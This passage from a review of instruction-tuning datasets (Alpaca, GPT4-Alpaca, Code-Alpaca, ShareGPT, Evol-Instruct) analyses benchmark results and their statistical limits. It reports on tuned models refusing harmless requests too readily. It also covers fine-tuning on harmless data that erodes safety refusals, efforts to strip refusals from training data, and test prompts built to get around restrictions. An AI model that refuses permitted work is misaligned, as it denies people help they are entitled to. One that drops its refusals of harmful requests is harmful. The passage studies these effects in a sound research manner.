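The highest-rated examples gave better scores than the random ones on every test, so the ratings carry some information. But they beat the full dataset only slightly on three tests (by less than one problem on HumanEval), and the full dataset scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU. The 7B models show the same pattern. Filtering mainly improved open-ended answers.

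Chen and colleagues conclude that most of Alpaca is low quality, but about 39,000 examples, three-quarters of the dataset, scored at least 4 out of 5 in their own ratings, which suggests a milder conclusion. A model trained on those 39,000 beat one trained on the full dataset on only two of the four sets of requests. If bad examples were the main problem, removing the worst quarter should have helped more. The stricter threshold may have worked partly because ChatGPT gave its highest ratings to fuller answers, or to answers more like its own, and not just to correct ones.

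### The same instructions with answers from GPT-4

Peng and colleagues made GPT4-Alpaca in 2023, and Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on both versions of the data.

| | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 52,002 | 52,002 |
| Mean prompt length (tokens) | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Mean response length (tokens) | 64.6 | 161.8 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 21.9 | 63.1 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 58.1 | 1.2 |
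| TruthfulQA | 39.8 | 56.7 |
| MMLU | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| GSM8K | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 36.6 |

The win rate almost tripled and toxic output nearly disappeared. In the 7B models, the win rate similarly rose to 57.3% and toxic output fell to 3.9%. Since the instructions were the same, the responses caused these changes, rather than any difference in subject or difficulty.

The effect on knowledge and reasoning was much smaller. MMLU rose by 1.9 points. The GPT4-Alpaca model solved 14 more of the 200 arithmetic questions and 11 more of the 164 programming problems, gains that are close to or within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues did find that it scored higher than the Alpaca model on all twelve skills in FLASK, which grades written answers. It still scored lower than GPT-3.5, so better responses evidently couldn't make up for the limits of a 13B base model.

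The fall in toxic output probably comes in large part from refusals. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), researchers who wanted models to write persuasive messages first removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model" from GPT4-Alpaca, the successor to *Alpaca*. GPT-4 itself produced toxic text for 10.6% of the ToxiGen prompts, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on its answers. The gap fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that tuned models learn to refuse too readily.

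The reason the win rate rose is less clear. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than text-davinci-003, but its responses are also two and a half times as long. GPT-4 was also the judge, and may have rated these responses higher for both their length and their style. Two other datasets from the same study help a little in separating these explanations.

| Training data | Source of the responses | Mean response length (tokens) | Win rate, 13B | ToxiGen, 13B |
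|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 21.9 | 41.2 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 58.1 | 5.2 |

Baize has a stronger teacher than Alpaca but slightly shorter responses, and its win rate is the same. Open Assistant has no teacher model, but its long, human-written responses gave a win rate close to GPT4-Alpaca's. Both comparisons suggest that length matters more to the win rate than the strength of the teacher, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions of Alpaca because these datasets also differ in their instructions.

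Separating the effect of the teacher's quality from that of response length would require two more versions of Alpaca, one with GPT-4 responses of about 65 tokens and one with text-davinci-003 responses of about 160. The main cause would be the teacher's quality if the short GPT-4 responses produced a high win rate, or length if the long text-davinci-003 responses did. A stronger model is also not necessarily a better teacher (*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, 2024).

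### Losing refusals after harmless training

Training on Alpaca made LLaMA 13B less likely to write toxic text, but it can make models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests more likely to answer them. Qi and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had been through extensive safety training. They tuned each model for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, the Databricks dataset, then gave it harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

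| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

(The starting rates differ between datasets because the researchers used each dataset's standard system prompt, the general directions that a model receives before a user's message.)

Neither dataset is meant to teach harmful behaviour, and the people who use them usually just want a more helpful model. The same few categories tended to be the most damaged, whatever the model or dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered those categories less thoroughly, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining data.

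The loss may occur because Alpaca gives a model tens of thousands of examples of doing what a user asks and few or no examples of refusing. Another possible explanation is that further training disturbs what the model learned before, whatever the examples contain. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make training less stable, generally led to more harmful answers, which fits the second explanation. The results of adding refusals give some support to the first.

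When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of refusals into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more brought no clear benefit. All three rates were at least three times the model's original 5.5%. The researchers had expected only a partial recovery, because OpenAI's safety training had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. A few hundred sample refusals may not replace that training.

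GPT4-Alpaca could help separate the two explanations, since it has the same instructions as Alpaca but includes refusals in its responses. If tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it did much less damage than tuning on Alpaca, the lack of refusals in Alpaca would be the more likely cause. If the damage were similar, the more likely cause would be further training itself, and choosing different responses would do little to prevent the damage.

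## Code-Alpaca: programming tasks

*Code Alpaca* (Chaudhary, 2023) applied Alpaca's method and teacher model to programming. Because the two datasets are otherwise closely matched, comparing models tuned on them can help show whether narrow training data improve a model in their own domain, and whether training on programming tasks improves its reasoning in other domains.

### What changed from Alpaca

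Chaudhary rewrote Stanford's prompt so that text-davinci-003 would produce tasks about writing, editing and optimising code, and replaced the 175 general seed tasks with 21 programming ones. This produced about 20,000 examples for under $200.

A page of online notes titled *Code Alpaca* reproduces the start of the prompt, which closely follows Alpaca's except that it mentions code.

With so few seed tasks, the same ones must have appeared in the prompts repeatedly. If each request included three seeds and returned up to 16 new tasks, as in Stanford's code, generating the 20,022 examples took at least 1,252 requests. Each seed would then have appeared in nearly 180 requests on average, compared with just over 50 for Alpaca's seeds. Code-Alpaca may therefore be narrow even for a programming dataset.

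The table paraphrases three examples from *CodeAlpaca 20k*, a copy of the dataset on the Hugging Face website.

| Instruction | Response |
|---|---|
| Create an array of the even numbers from 1 to 10 | `arr = [2, 4, 6, 8, 10]` |
| Give an equation for the height of a triangle, using an angle and the side lengths | Opposite side × sin(angle) / side |
| Write a method that replaces a given string with other characters (input: "Hello World!" and "Greetings!") | A Python function that puts the new text wherever it finds a space |

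The array task belongs to the Coding domain and mainly requires Logical Correctness. It is about as easy as printing "Hello World", FLASK's example of the lowest difficulty level. The triangle task is mathematics, and its answer is wrong because a length times a sine divided by another length is a pure number, not a height. The third response doesn't fit the instruction, which never mentions spaces.

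None of the three responses includes an explanation. The average response length of 68 tokens leaves room for a short program but little reasoning in words, so a model tuned on Code-Alpaca is trained on many finished solutions and few descriptions of how to reach one. The shortest response in the Hugging Face copy is empty.

### Better programs, weaker conversation

Code-Alpaca clearly improves programming. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA 13B one attempt at each HumanEval problem, Code-Alpaca was the only one of their twelve datasets that raised the score. It raised the 7B model's score from 11.0 to 16.6, while the next best dataset, GPT4-Alpaca, reached 13.2. Alpaca lowered the score slightly at both sizes, so the improvement comes from the programming content, not the teacher model or response length.

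The benefit didn't extend to open-ended requests. The 13B Code-Alpaca model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.1 points below the Alpaca model's. With 805 requests, the margin of error for this difference is about 3.8 points, so the gap is probably real. The 7B models had a gap of the same size.

Alpaca also made the models clearly less toxic, but Code-Alpaca did not. The 13B Code-Alpaca model wrote toxic text every time for four of the 14 groups in the test. Text-davinci-003 wrote the responses in both datasets, so the models evidently learned some restraint from its answers to general requests that they didn't learn from its programs.

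### FLASK's finding on Logical Thinking

Ye and colleagues found that the Code-Alpaca model scored higher than the Alpaca model on Logical Thinking, and concluded that instruction tuning on code improves this ability. They show the scores in a chart, without giving the numbers.

The comparison is fairer than most, but Alpaca has 2.6 times as many examples as Code-Alpaca. Both models went through their data twice, so the Alpaca model had far more training. It is hard to say which model this favoured. When Ye and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on ShareGPT for different numbers of epochs, Logical Correctness kept improving with longer training, but Logical Robustness declined after the first epoch.

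Poor grading probably doesn't explain the result, at least for Logical Correctness. GPT-4's scores for that skill correlated with human scores at 0.896, the highest of the twelve skills. The correlation for Logical Efficiency was lower, at 0.640.

A more serious problem is that FLASK partly measures Logical Thinking with programming tasks. The definitions of two of the three Logical Thinking skills refer to code. The test set includes 20 questions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and 40 from five other programming collections, including HumanEval. Its more general sources probably contain some programming tasks too.

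The sixty programming questions are less than 4% of the test set, but they must be a larger share of the questions graded for logic. If programming tasks made up a quarter of the questions for one skill, a lead of 0.4 on those tasks alone, on FLASK's scale of 1 to 5, would raise the average for that skill by 0.1. The Code-Alpaca model could therefore lead on Logical Thinking just because it writes better programs.

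The gaps between the five models in Logical Thinking shrank on the questions with very short reference answers. Few programs fit into four words, so this subset must exclude nearly all the programming tasks, and the smaller gaps are some evidence that those tasks contributed to the difference. But much of the change came from the FLAN V2 model catching up, which is unrelated to code. Ye and colleagues had already labelled every question by domain, so they could have compared the two models again without the Coding questions.

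### Reasoning without code

Wang and colleagues' results come from the same two models, because Ye and colleagues used their checkpoints. On GSM8K, which contains no programming, the 13B Code-Alpaca model solved 27 of 200 problems (13.5%) and the Alpaca model 19 (9.5%). By the earlier formula, the margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.135 \times 0.865}{200} + \frac{0.095 \times 0.905}{200}} \approx 0.062$$

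or 6.2 points, more than the gap of 4 points. The full test has 1,319 problems. With all of them the margin would have been 2.4 points, and the same gap would have been significant.

Other results from the study don't suggest that the gap is real. The 7B Code-Alpaca model solved 14 problems and the 7B Alpaca model 15. When the 13B models answered without writing out their reasoning, Alpaca solved 14 and Code-Alpaca 9. On BBH, the 13B Alpaca model scored 1.0 point higher with written reasoning and 0.1 higher without it.

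The untuned 13B model solved 29 GSM8K problems, more than either tuned model. Even if the Code-Alpaca model's lead over the other tuned model is real, it wouldn't show that code taught the model to reason, because Code-Alpaca may simply have caused less forgetting.

### Equal amounts of academic tasks, code and chat

In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared datasets of equal size. They took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and P3, the pool of academic tasks that also went into FLAN V2, and tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on each dataset separately and on every combination.

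They tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, HumanEval and 1,180 of FLASK's questions. GPT-4 graded the FLASK answers on eight skills, of which only Logical Correctness is in FLASK's Logical Thinking category. In the table, each cell gives the 7B model's score, then the 13B model's. FLASK scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Six multiple-choice tests | HumanEval, one attempt | Logical Correctness | Mean of eight skills |
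|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.64 / 58.75 | 13.72 / 15.43 | not graded | not graded |
| Alpaca | 56.91 / 60.97 | 13.48 / 15.06 | 47.6 / 53.6 | 60.6 / 64.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 56.17 / 60.72 | 16.22 / 17.87 | 48.8 / 57.2 | 57.4 / 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.15 / 61.13 | 4.63 / 0.30 | 47.2 / 49.4 | 45.8 / 47.8 |
| Alpaca and Code-Alpaca | 56.08 / 59.50 | 17.50 / 17.07 | 49.0 / 55.6 | 61.2 / 65.6 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.94 / 60.98 | 13.84 / 8.29 | 48.4 / 53.0 | 58.2 / 61.0 |
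| Code-Alpaca and P3 | 57.94 / 61.89 | 16.77 / 18.23 | 47.0 / 53.0 | 54.2 / 58.2 |
| All three | 57.07 / 61.03 | 15.98 / 20.24 | 50.4 / 51.6 | 59.6 / 61.4 |

Code-Alpaca again improved programming, but by only about 2.5 points at each size, half as much as in the first LLaMA models. With ten attempts per problem, the 13B model's score fell from 26.22 to 24.39. But adding Code-Alpaca to any other training set raised the one-attempt score, most of all with P3, which on its own left the 13B model almost unable to produce a working program.

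Code-Alpaca beat Alpaca on only one of the eight skills, Logical Correctness, and did so at both sizes. This repeats Ye and colleagues' finding with equal numbers of examples and a newer base model. But the leads of 1.2 and 3.6 points are small, equivalent to 0.06 and 0.18 on the original five-point scale. Each question has three skill labels, so there are at most 442 graded questions per skill on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a guess, the margin of error for that many questions is about 0.2. The questions also come from FLASK, so the problem with programming tasks remains.

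The results for mixtures are less consistent. Adding Code-Alpaca to another training set raised Logical Correctness in four of six cases and lowered it in two. The largest gain was 3.6 points, for the 13B model trained on P3, and the largest loss was 1.4, for the 13B model trained on Alpaca and P3.

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that adding code instructions to general ones improves a model's conversational skills as well as its programming. Adding Code-Alpaca to Alpaca raised the mean score across the eight skills by 0.6 points in the 7B model and 1.6 in the 13B model. But the combined set had 40,000 examples and Alpaca alone had 20,000, so the gain could have come from the amount of data rather than its subject. The researchers could easily have checked this with a control of 40,000 Alpaca examples, since the full dataset has 52,000.

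But the same addition lowered the average on the multiple-choice tests by 0.8 and 1.5 points. When used as the only training data, Code-Alpaca gave lower scores than Alpaca for Readability, Conciseness and especially Completeness, where the 7B Code-Alpaca model scored 40.2 and the Alpaca model 48.0. A model that has learned to reply with only code might well leave out details that a reader needs.

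### Less forgetting as an explanation

The MMLU scores from the two studies support the idea that Code-Alpaca disturbs a model's other abilities less than Alpaca does. The table shows how much each dataset changed the score when the prompt had no solved examples.

| Base model | Alpaca | Code-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +10.1 | +2.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | +2.7 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | +1.4 | +0.2 |
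| Llama 2 13B | −4.3 | −0.6 |

In all four models, Code-Alpaca changed the score less than Alpaca did, whether Alpaca raised or lowered it. The number of examples can't be the reason for the two Llama 2 models, because it was the same for both datasets. The 4.3-point loss in Llama 2 13B is too large to be chance on a test with over 14,000 questions.

If Alpaca changes how a model answers ordinary questions and Code-Alpaca mostly does not, the Code-Alpaca model will look better wherever Alpaca lowers scores. This would explain the 13B models' GSM8K results even if training on programming did not improve arithmetic. Results on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, fit this explanation. Alpaca lowered the Llama 2 scores by 1.9 and 0.7 points, while Code-Alpaca left the 7B score unchanged and raised the 13B score by 1.5.

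### Later evidence on code and mathematics

Harada and colleagues report that code data helped with mathematics tasks in their 2025 experiments, and they take this as a sign of transfer between domains.

There is less evidence for Code-Alpaca in particular. By the same team's figures, OLMo 7B solved five more GSM8K problems after training on Code-Alpaca and seven more after training on Alpaca. Because OLMo solved so few of the problems to begin with, a stronger base model might have shown a difference between the two datasets.

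Length also complicates the comparison. Harada and colleagues used the cleaned edition of Alpaca, and their sample averaged 122 words per example, compared with 44 for Code-Alpaca. The original Alpaca is more useful for comparison because it matches Code-Alpaca in length. Magicoder, their other programming dataset, had broader benefits, but its examples averaged 300 words. They may contain more explanation, so the benefits could come from reasoning written out in words rather than from the code.

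Any transfer from code to arithmetic also seems small compared with the effect of teaching step-by-step reasoning directly. LLaMA 13B solved almost three times as many GSM8K problems after training on CoT, a set of academic tasks with human-written explanations, as it did after training on Code-Alpaca.

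## ShareGPT: conversations from real users

ShareGPT is the only one of the five datasets whose requests come from people who wanted the answers. They asked follow-up questions, changed their minds and pasted in their own work. ChatGPT wrote most of the replies, so a model tuned on ShareGPT learns to imitate ChatGPT on whatever these people asked. In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether such a model gains any of ChatGPT's ability or only copies its style.

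### From shared links to training blocks

The Vicuna Team (2023) collected Vicuna's training conversations through ShareGPT's public interface. The responses cost them nothing, and training the 13B model cost about $300.

The team converted the web pages' HTML back into plain formatted text and removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, which describes a public copy of the data, includes an example in which ChatGPT's reply to a question about the SAS programming language begins with layout code. A model trained on such replies would learn to write the layout code too.

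The team also cut long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, four times the limit Stanford used for Alpaca. By Wang and colleagues' averages, a request and its reply take about 430 tokens together, so a block has room for four or five exchanges. A conversation with ten exchanges would be split across three blocks, and the second and third would start partway through the conversation.

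*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) includes an example message in which the user tells ChatGPT to return to an earlier analysis of a software market, then asks how to estimate the market's size. If a block began with this message, cutting off the earlier analysis, the model would learn to answer confidently about an analysis it had never seen. Longer blocks, such as those Ivison and colleagues later used, make such cuts less frequent.

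### Copies, consent and licences

Other researchers had to rely on copies that volunteers had collected.

| Copy | Size | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's training set | About 70,000 conversations | HTML converted, some conversations removed |
| Early Hugging Face copy | About 52,000 conversations | Collected before ShareGPT closed its interface |
| Later Hugging Face copy | About 90,000 conversations | Collected the same way |
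| Used by Wang and colleagues | 168,864 blocks | HTML removed, no further filtering |
| Used by Gudibande and colleagues | About 50,000 of 90,000 conversations | Duplicate requests and non-English conversations removed |

Wang and colleagues took their copy of ShareGPT from a collection called ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered. An anonymous Hugging Face account, anon8231489123, published the collection and last updated it in April 2023.

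People put conversations on ShareGPT to show them to others, which does not mean they agreed to have them used as training data. By contrast, the people who wrote the Dolly and Open Assistant data knew that their text was for training models.

The licence is also doubtful. The Vicuna Team limited its online demo to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for generated data and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Wang and colleagues list their copy under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. But an anonymous uploader who neither wrote the requests nor ran ChatGPT probably could not grant rights to either side of the conversations.

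A later collection of publicly shared chats, Hugging Face's *sharetrawl*, has much stricter conditions. Its maintainers approve each applicant by hand and forbid commercial use and redistribution. Users must also delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed.

### Who shared their conversations

ShareGPT contains no information about its users. To end up in the dataset, someone had to use ChatGPT in its first months, know about the website and think a conversation was worth sharing. This probably favoured English speakers who work with computers.

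Ye and colleagues found that Coding and Technology made up a large share of their ShareGPT sample. Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 random requests by hand and classed 16% as coding, 16% as general questions and 31% as text generation. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *WildChat* that 92% of the exchanges are in English.

WildChat is a collection of just over a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face. Before using the service, people had to agree to data collection and then separately confirm that their data could be published. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details before release.

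Coding made up only a small share of the opening requests in 1,000 English ShareGPT conversations. The researchers who classified them had expected most users to come from the IT community, which could have led to many coding questions.

| Type of request in WildChat | Share |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, or creative writing | 61.9% |
| Analysis or explanation of decisions | 13.6% |
| Coding | 6.7% |
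| Factual information | 6.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6.1% |

Coding is more than twice as common in the ShareGPT sample, but that sample has only 50 requests, of which eight (16%) are about coding. The margin of error on that 16% is about 10 points either way, slightly more than the 9-point gap, and the two studies used different categories. The gap is plausible given Ye and colleagues' finding, but its size is very uncertain.

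WildChat isn't a neutral sample of chatbot users either. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, found a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to use in Midjourney, an image generator. These requests may account for some of the large writing share. Links to the service also circulated on Reddit, so users of particular forums may be over-represented.

Toxic messages are also more common in WildChat than in ShareGPT, partly because WildChat's users were anonymous. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT. Most of the toxic messages in WildChat were sexual, and ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share, which seldom include that kind.

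Conversations collected with consent may still not be natural. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses the larger WildChat-4.8M, reports huge spikes in daily use late in the collection period. The study used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

WildChat works as a substitute for ShareGPT in training. Zhao, Ren and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on an early part of it with Vicuna's training settings. The model scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna 7B. It won 31% of direct comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. It did especially well on roleplay and coding, so the small share of coding requests doesn't seem to have hurt it, possibly because a small share of such a large dataset can still be thousands of examples.

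### How close Vicuna came to ChatGPT

The Vicuna Team announced that its model had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's comparison of the two models' answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten. ChatGPT's total was 693 and Vicuna's was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's.

The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the ratio overstates the quality of weak models. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the untuned LLaMA 13B, LLaMA scored 513 and Vicuna 694. By that ratio, LLaMA would have 74% of Vicuna's quality, even though it often fails to follow instructions. GPT-4 was also poor at judging coding and mathematics, where Vicuna was weak.

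Ye and colleagues compared Vicuna 13B with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on each FLASK skill.

| Skill | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Robustness | 2.26 | 3.94 | 1.68 |
| Logical Correctness | 2.57 | 3.77 | 1.20 |
| Logical Efficiency | 2.85 | 4.26 | 1.41 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.90 | 0.53 |
| Commonsense Understanding | 3.48 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
| Comprehension | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.44 |
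| Insightfulness | 3.03 | 3.28 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.79 | 0.35 |
| Metacognition | 3.45 | 3.77 | 0.32 |
| Readability | 4.65 | 4.86 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.56 | 0.20 |
| Harmlessness | 4.50 | 4.90 | 0.40 |

The gap averages 1.43 points for Logical Thinking and 0.59 for Background Knowledge, but only 0.34 for Problem Handling and 0.27 for User Alignment. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can imitate the last two abilities almost completely.

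The conclusion about Logical Thinking is safer than the one about User Alignment, because nearly every model gets a high score for Readability. The eight models compared, including GPT-4, scored between 4.57 and 4.86 on Readability, and Vicuna's gap of 0.21 covers 72% of that range. Logical Correctness scores run from 2.57 to 4.22, and Vicuna's gap covers 73% of that range. Relative to the range of scores, Vicuna is about equally far behind on both skills.

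Human raters also hardly agreed about Readability (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.089, compared with 0.730 for Logical Correctness). A better test of whether a model has learned ChatGPT's style would measure specific features of its answers and include the untuned model.

### Style or ability

To make such measurements, Gudibande and colleagues built a broad training set from their 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform. They then tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

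For each request, they compared the tuned model's answer with ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
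| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models learned ChatGPT's style, starting with its authoritative tone. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers left out coding requests because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers, so the ratings missed a likely weakness.

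A good style can hide serious errors. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a conclusion, just as ChatGPT did, but Gudibande and colleagues judged its answer completely inaccurate.

They tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions. They also trained models on a narrow set of about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in imitation of ten examples from that test. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

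| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation set | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation set | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad set also didn't improve scores on MMLU or HumanEval, and adding more of it didn't help. Larger base models did considerably better. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches style but adds little knowledge, and that developers of open models should work on better base models instead.

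These Natural Questions results are weaker evidence about what the models know than they appear. As on TydiQA, a longer answer can lose credit even if it contains the right name, and the answers in the narrow set are only a few words long. That set's six thousand questions can't contain many of the facts the test requires, so it probably helped by teaching the right form of answer. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of some tests.

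The training settings could also have contributed. Gudibande and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.002, a hundred times the rate Wang and colleagues used for models of the same size. If that isn't a misprint, such large updates may have damaged what the models had already learned. The narrow set would have done less damage under the same settings, because training on it would have ended after fewer than 200 steps, before the learning rate reached its maximum at step 1,000.

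Wang and colleagues replied that the large differences between their datasets show that imitation can improve a model's ability if the data are diverse enough. They agreed that no existing dataset brought a model close to the best commercial models.

On the tests that both studies used, their results differ less than their conclusions do. Wang and colleagues' 13B ShareGPT model made its large gain in arithmetic with written-out reasoning, which Gudibande and colleagues did not test.

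*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later paper from the Vicuna developers, provides the best evidence on how the amount of training data affects the model. It compares versions of LLaMA 7B trained on ShareGPT sets of different sizes, and tests them on MMLU with five examples in each prompt.

| LLaMA 7B trained on | Training tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
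| Nothing further | 0 | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| A larger ShareGPT set | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| All the ShareGPT data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

A model tuned on three thousand conversations scored about as well on MT-Bench as one tuned on 77 times as many tokens, which supports the view that a model learns style quickly. But the MMLU score rose by nearly 10 points between the smallest and largest ShareGPT sets, which contradicts Gudibande and colleagues' finding that more data doesn't help. The 13B model's score also rose, from 47.0 to 52.1. The prompt included five examples, so practice with the format is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

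The table also helps separate the effect of ShareGPT's content from that of its size. Alpaca and the selected conversations contain nearly the same number of tokens, yet the model tuned on the conversations scored 1.4 points higher on MT-Bench and 2.8 points lower on MMLU. ShareGPT's advantage in conversation therefore doesn't depend on its size, but its advantage on MMLU may. The comparison is imperfect because the developers chose the 3,000 conversations for quality, and because GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers like those in ShareGPT.

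### Refusals learned from ChatGPT

When ChatGPT declined a request, ShareGPT recorded the refusal as the correct response. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that models trained on such answers learn when to refuse and how to word the refusal. Gudibande and colleagues found that models produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers consider this a benefit of imitation because developers don't have to pay people to write safety examples.

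Some users wanted ChatGPT's refusals removed from the data. In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked for a model trained on the "unfiltered" collection because it had fewer replies with phrases such as "as an AI model". The name is confusing because someone made this collection by filtering out many of the refusals.

Such filtering can remove useful answers along with unwanted ones. For example, FLASK's Metacognition skill rewards an answer such as "As an AI model, I can't taste food". A filter that searches for phrases like "As an AI model" would delete both this answer and a refusal to write an insult.

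Wang and colleagues probably trained on data that still contained the refusals. The unfiltered collection includes a folder labelled as raw data with the HTML cleaned, and they used that folder without doing any filtering of their own. This fits their finding that the ShareGPT models produced almost no toxic text.

These models refused more than ChatGPT itself, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They argue that ChatGPT balances refusals against helpfulness, while the imitation models refuse anything even moderately toxic. This is plausible, because a stock apology is easier to copy than the judgement of when to use it. On TruthfulQA, larger models gave more correct facts but also hedged and refused more often, so their overall scores barely improved.

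FLASK's results suggest that models imitate refusals incompletely as well as excessively. Vicuna scored below GPT-3.5 on Harmlessness, and the gap widened on the 89 hardest questions, where Vicuna scored 2.67 and GPT-3.5 scored 4.17. Few of those questions concern Harmlessness, so the wider gap is uncertain. But FLASK includes prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and a model that had learned to refuse only obviously harmful requests could easily fail on them.

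Tuning the same base model on ShareGPT with and without refusals would test the conjecture directly. Both models would be tested on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If the refusals caused overfitting, only the model trained on them would frequently refuse the harmless requests.

### More than one pass through the data

When Ye and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on ShareGPT for different numbers of epochs, most of the improvement came in the first epoch. After that, Logical Correctness kept improving the most, followed by smaller gains in Logical Efficiency, Factuality, Completeness and Conciseness. Readability, Harmlessness and Logical Robustness declined.

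The decline in Readability may be partly noise, because GPT-4's repeated gradings of that skill agreed poorly (an alpha of 0.329). Its gradings of Harmlessness were more consistent (0.738). Harmlessness also fell, when it should have risen if longer training simply made the model refuse more, though FLASK's definition of Harmlessness also includes bias and safety advice.

It is harder to explain why Logical Correctness rose while Logical Robustness fell. The model may have reached more correct answers through less consistent steps. Ye and colleagues suggest training separate expert models for different skills, since no single number of epochs suits every skill.

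The results are also relevant to the dispute over imitation. Gudibande and colleagues trained for one epoch, whereas Zhao, Ren and colleagues trained for three with Vicuna's settings. One epoch is enough to learn most of ChatGPT's style, but it may miss later gains in Factuality and Logical Correctness. Those gains are limited, since Vicuna still scored 1.2 points below GPT-3.5 on Logical Correctness. When Ye and colleagues compared models from 7B to 65B trained on the same mixture, logical skills improved rapidly with size, while Readability and Harmlessness improved slowly.

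## Evol-Instruct: instructions rewritten to be harder

Evol-Instruct is the only one of the five datasets whose developers set out to make the instructions difficult. *WizardLM* explains that writing instructions by hand is slow and that people struggle to come up with very complex ones, so the researchers had ChatGPT write them instead. They reported that their model, also called WizardLM, gave better answers than Vicuna, but Ye and colleagues found little difference between the two models.

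The disagreement is hard to settle because an instruction can become harder by requiring more knowledge, by including more constraints, or both, and studies of difficulty don't all measure the same thing.

### Six kinds of rewriting

Evol-Instruct starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. In each round, ChatGPT receives every instruction with one of six rewriting prompts, picked at random. The last column of the table lists each prompt's expected effect.

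| Prompt | What ChatGPT should do | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add a condition that the answer must meet | More requirements |
| Deepen | Ask about the subject in more depth or breadth | More knowledge, often more requirements |
| Make concrete | Replace general concepts with specific ones | More knowledge |
| Add reasoning steps | Make the solution take several explicit steps | More reasoning |
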